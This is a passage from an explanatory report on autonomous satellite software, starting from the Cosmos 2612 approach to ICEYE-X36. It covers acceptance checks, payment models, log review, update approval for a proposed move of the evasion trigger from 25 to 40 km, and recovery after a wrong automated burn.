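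Eurasia Review's *A Russian Satellite Is Shadowing A Commercial Spacecraft* reports that satellite tracker Marco Langbroek recorded a series of adjustments by Cosmos 2612 between 30 September and 16 October, then an apparently very close pass on 18 October. He saw no sign in the orbital data that anything had struck ICEYE-X36, but such data could not show whether the satellite still worked fully.

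Nobody has publicly established how close the two satellites came. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) gives 26 metres on 19 October, though its shareable text calls this a prediction. UNN's *How did it happen that a Russian satellite nearly collided with ICEYE* (2026) says the figure has a large margin of error and gives a range of up to several kilometres. Other estimates are 200 and 500 metres. An automatic rule to move the satellite at 100 metres would have been triggered at 26 metres, but not at 200 or 500.

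At the United Nations on 21 October, an American adviser called the approach "deliberately reckless" and said it appeared consistent with a weapons operation in orbit. Eckel reports in *US Accuses Russia Of ‘Deliberately Reckless’ Move With Military Satellite Flyby* that Russia's delegate called the American claims "absurd" but did not directly address the manoeuvre. In a November interview with Der Spiegel, Modrzewski called war in space a reality (UA.News, *Russian satellite pressured a satellite of Finnish startup Iceye*, 2026).

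Who would have authorised an automatic evasion depends partly on whose satellite it was, and sources describe it differently. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) called it Pentagon property, while Eckel describes a commercial satellite operated by a Finnish company. RUSI says it provides essential intelligence to Ukraine's forces, but Eurasia Review finds no public proof that this satellite supported any Ukrainian operation. If the Pentagon owned it, the American chain of command would have had a claim to decide. If it was an ordinary commercial satellite, ICEYE could have decided, subject to its licence and contracts.

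The evidence favours ICEYE, because the company had already moved the satellite after the May approach. It is not publicly known whether it consulted Washington or a customer first. Its customers also had an interest, since a burn uses fuel and can delay their images, and the wrong move could provoke the other side.

An automatic evasion would probably have achieved little. Eighteen days passed between the first recorded adjustment and the close pass, ample time for a person to decide, and the Russian satellites had responded to ICEYE's earlier move. The close-approach rule would not have applied anyway, because it covers only unidentified spacecraft and Cosmos 2612 was known throughout.

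The last stage is harder. Orbital Radar lists the relative speed as 0.00 km/s, which means less than 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, Cosmos 2612 would cover the final 10 km in 33 minutes, and a satellite in low orbit can easily be out of contact for that long. But if the thrusters are weak, starting early matters more than deciding quickly. A 100 kg satellite with a one-millinewton electric thruster would gain 2 cm/s in those 33 minutes and move about 20 metres. The same change of speed made a day earlier would move it about 5 km, though the other satellite could follow.

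Eurasia Review argues that operators, customers and allies should agree in advance how to respond to such an approach. For ICEYE-X36, an agreement could have authorised the company to make one move, named the governments it had to inform, and settled who would pay for the fuel and lost images. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) predicts more approaches of this kind as armed forces rely on commercial satellites.

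### What the buyer should receive and check

The handover is the customer's best chance to find gaps, because the supplier still wants its final payment. The customer should receive the following items in writing and check each one itself.

| Item | What the buyer should check |
|---|---|
| List of delegated decisions | Each action in the software appears in the commander's order, and the software can take no others |
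| Test evidence | The tests used the version on delivery, and the buyer's own staff can repeat a sample |
| Known failure conditions | The supplier names specific ones, such as a false range reading, and gives the response to each |
| Log format | An outside engineer can reconstruct a test burn from the log alone |
| Limits on updates | The satellite rejects an update that the force has not approved |
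| AI supplier's usage restrictions | They permit every planned use, including use in wartime |
| Means of switching the function off | It works from the force's own console and through the backup receiver |

*Decisions without deciders* gives a useful minimum for the log, which should record what the system observed, how confident it was, which options it considered, how it scored them, and which version of the model was running. The options matter because a reviewer can judge a choice only against its alternatives. The article says buyers should include this requirement in the request for bids, score bids on it, and have it demonstrated at acceptance. It argues that suppliers will otherwise leave the feature out because it will earn them no points.

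A fixed decision tree can log its answers to eight questions instead of scores. In a network that divides bandwidth thousands of times a second, a record of every choice may be too large to keep. The buyer could then require full records whenever a priority user loses service and only samples at other times.

The satellite company may use a planning program from a second firm, which calls a language model from a third. The military buyer needs the third firm's terms as well, because a ban on military use could stop the planning program during an operation. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy addresses this for American purchases but does not cover foreign buyers. AI companies also often retire models within a few years, while a geostationary satellite may serve for fifteen. The contract should therefore provide a fixed copy of the model or set a date by which the customer will have tested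 a replacement.

The buyer should test the agent's off switch without the company's staff present. Switching off the agent should leave ordinary collision avoidance and fault protection running. In a shared fleet, one customer usually can't switch off software that serves everyone, so it needs a backup service and the right to withdraw its own traffic or tasks.

### How forces pay for the software

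Armed forces publish little about how they accept such software, and published prices rarely separate it from the spacecraft. Poland's order, for example, was worth about 860 million złoty in total. People in the industry often complain that armed forces resist recurring fees and would rather pay once for a finished product. American budgets encourage this, because Congress has traditionally funded the development, purchase and maintenance of equipment separately, and software updates do not fit neatly into any of the three. The Pentagon has had a separate purchasing route for software since 2020, and Hegseth made it the default in 2025.

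The companies have a reasonable case, because somebody must retest the software when a sensor ages or an opponent changes tactics, and a supplier that has received its last payment has little reason to do so. The armed forces also have a point, since a supplier that collects a yearly fee can threaten to switch off a function they depend on.

The force could pay once for a permanent licence to the fixed tree and the runtime guard, and yearly for specific work such as retesting, log analysis and warnings about newly discovered faults. If the yearly contract lapsed, the satellite would keep its last approved behaviour. The force should not pay per update, because the supplier would then earn more by changing software that already works.

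### Reviewing the log and noticing a change

When the link returns after the three-hour jam, the crew's first command should cancel the satellite's permission to burn, so that it doesn't maneuver while they investigate. They then confirm the satellite's health and position, and look for the visitor with a ground telescope or another satellite. They have about ten hours before the satellite swings back.

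The reviewer should read the log in detail only after that, aligning the records by time, as with the interrupted burn, looking for missing entries, and comparing the radar's ranges with independent tracking. If a company operates the satellite, the force should receive the raw log when the company does, because the company's own work may be at fault and a summary by its staff would not be independent evidence.

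The crew can find a wrong action in a single log, but they need a series of logs to detect a shift in behaviour. Signs of a shift include more blocked commands, larger burns for similar approaches, slower answers and more disagreements with the crew. Suppose the guard blocks two commands a month on average, then blocks seven in one month. If the blocks are independent and the usual rate has not changed, seven or more would occur in only about one month out of 220, so the crew should look for a cause. But a crew that watches 20 such counts makes 240 monthly comparisons a year, and should expect about one alarm this rare even if nothing is wrong.

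A shift can also come from outside the software, such as when more spacecraft move in nearby or a company changes its launch schedule. The reviewer can check whether the software or its surroundings caused the shift by replaying last year's recorded approaches through the current version. If the answers match last year's, the software hasn't changed and the surroundings probably have.

### Which updates need fresh approval

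The number of lines of code changed is a poor guide to whether an update needs a new signature. A complete rewrite of the program that displays telemetry may not change what the satellite does. But a new calibration that makes the radar read 1 km too short moves the real trigger from 25 km to 26 km, even though the file still lists 25 km.

Fresh approval from the commander is sensible if an update changes when the satellite acts, what it can do, which objects it reacts to, or how it measures any of these. A new version of a learned model also needs approval, even if the supplier calls it an improvement, because nobody can tell what changed by inspecting the model. So does moving the satellite to a new position, since its neighbours will be different. *Decisions without deciders* notes that duties in other industries survive a change of ownership. A satellite contract should also keep duties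 in force when ownership changes, and let the customer review the new owner's control over updates.

An urgent security fix should not wait weeks for a signature. The order can let an officer install one at once, provided that the permission to burn stays off until the team has tested the new version.

### An update that moves the trigger to 40 km

Suppose the supplier proposes moving the trigger for the evasive burn from 25 km to 40 km. It calls this a "parameter update" because only one number changes, and points out that an earlier burn needs less fuel. The table assumes, as before, that jamming begins when the visitor is 50 km away.

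| | Trigger at 25 km | Trigger at 40 km |
|---|---|---|
| Burn for 10 km of clearance | 2.2 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Total with the second burn to stop the swing | 4.4 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Time from start of jamming to burn | 83 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Time from declared loss of link to burn | 63 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Error in the predicted pass if the measured sideways speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s | 2.5 km | 4 km |
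| Shortest safe life of an hourly permission | 143 minutes | 93 minutes |

The supplier is right about the fuel for each burn, but the commander loses 50 minutes in which the link might have returned, and the satellite acts on a less certain prediction. The satellite will also react to approaching craft that it used to ignore. *See a Russian inspector satellite get up close and personal* (2024) reports that Russia's Luch-2 came within 10 km of a geostationary satellite in April 2024 and was 20 to 50 km from it in early June. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) says that American inspection satellites have also come within 10 km of other satellites. If such a craft had just manoeuvred and no longer matched the catalogue, an approach that stopped at 30 km could set off the new trigger but would not set off the old one.

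The team can estimate the effect by replaying the past year's logs as if the link had been down each time. If the old trigger would have caused one burn and the new trigger four, the yearly delta-v would rise from 4.4 m/s to 10.4 m/s, even though each burn would be smaller. The change saves fuel only if the number of burns rises by less than about 70%.

The original test of the tree's 256 combinations isn't enough to judge the change, because the logic is the same and the test would pass. The team needs new simulations of visitors that stop between 25 and 40 km. It should also repeat the hardware test, because the smaller burn still lasts about 195 seconds and would set off an old valve alarm at 180 seconds. On these figures, the commander should refuse the change for peacetime. She might accept it for a crisis, when she would rather move early.

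If she accepts, she signs a new order with a new number. The satellite should use the 40 km trigger only if the order number in its permission matches the one in the update. The crew should upload the change when no visitor is near, and the old version should stay in force until the satellite confirms that the new one is complete. Otherwise, a jammer that cuts the link during the upload could leave the satellite with a new threshold and an old order.

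### After a wrong action

Suppose the satellite burns because of a false range reading and drifts towards a neighbour. The crew and the commander would need to take these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Withdraw the permission to burn from this satellite and every other one that runs the same version.
2. Bring the satellite to a safe path, with a person approving each command.
3. Warn the neighbour's operator and anyone else whose spacecraft may be at risk.
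4. Copy the logs from the satellite, the control centre and the supplier before anyone changes the software.
5. Have engineers outside the supplier's team reproduce the failure.
6. Decide whether to restore the authority, narrow it or end it, and record the reasons.

The first step is easy for one military satellite. In a shared fleet of thousands, however, switching off all automatic movement could cause more collisions than the fault did, so the operator must be able to suspend one function at a time. The software can also stay in place after a delegation ends. The tree can keep calculating burns and sending them to the crew, who approve or reject each one. Their responses will help the commander decide whether the tree should ever act alone again.
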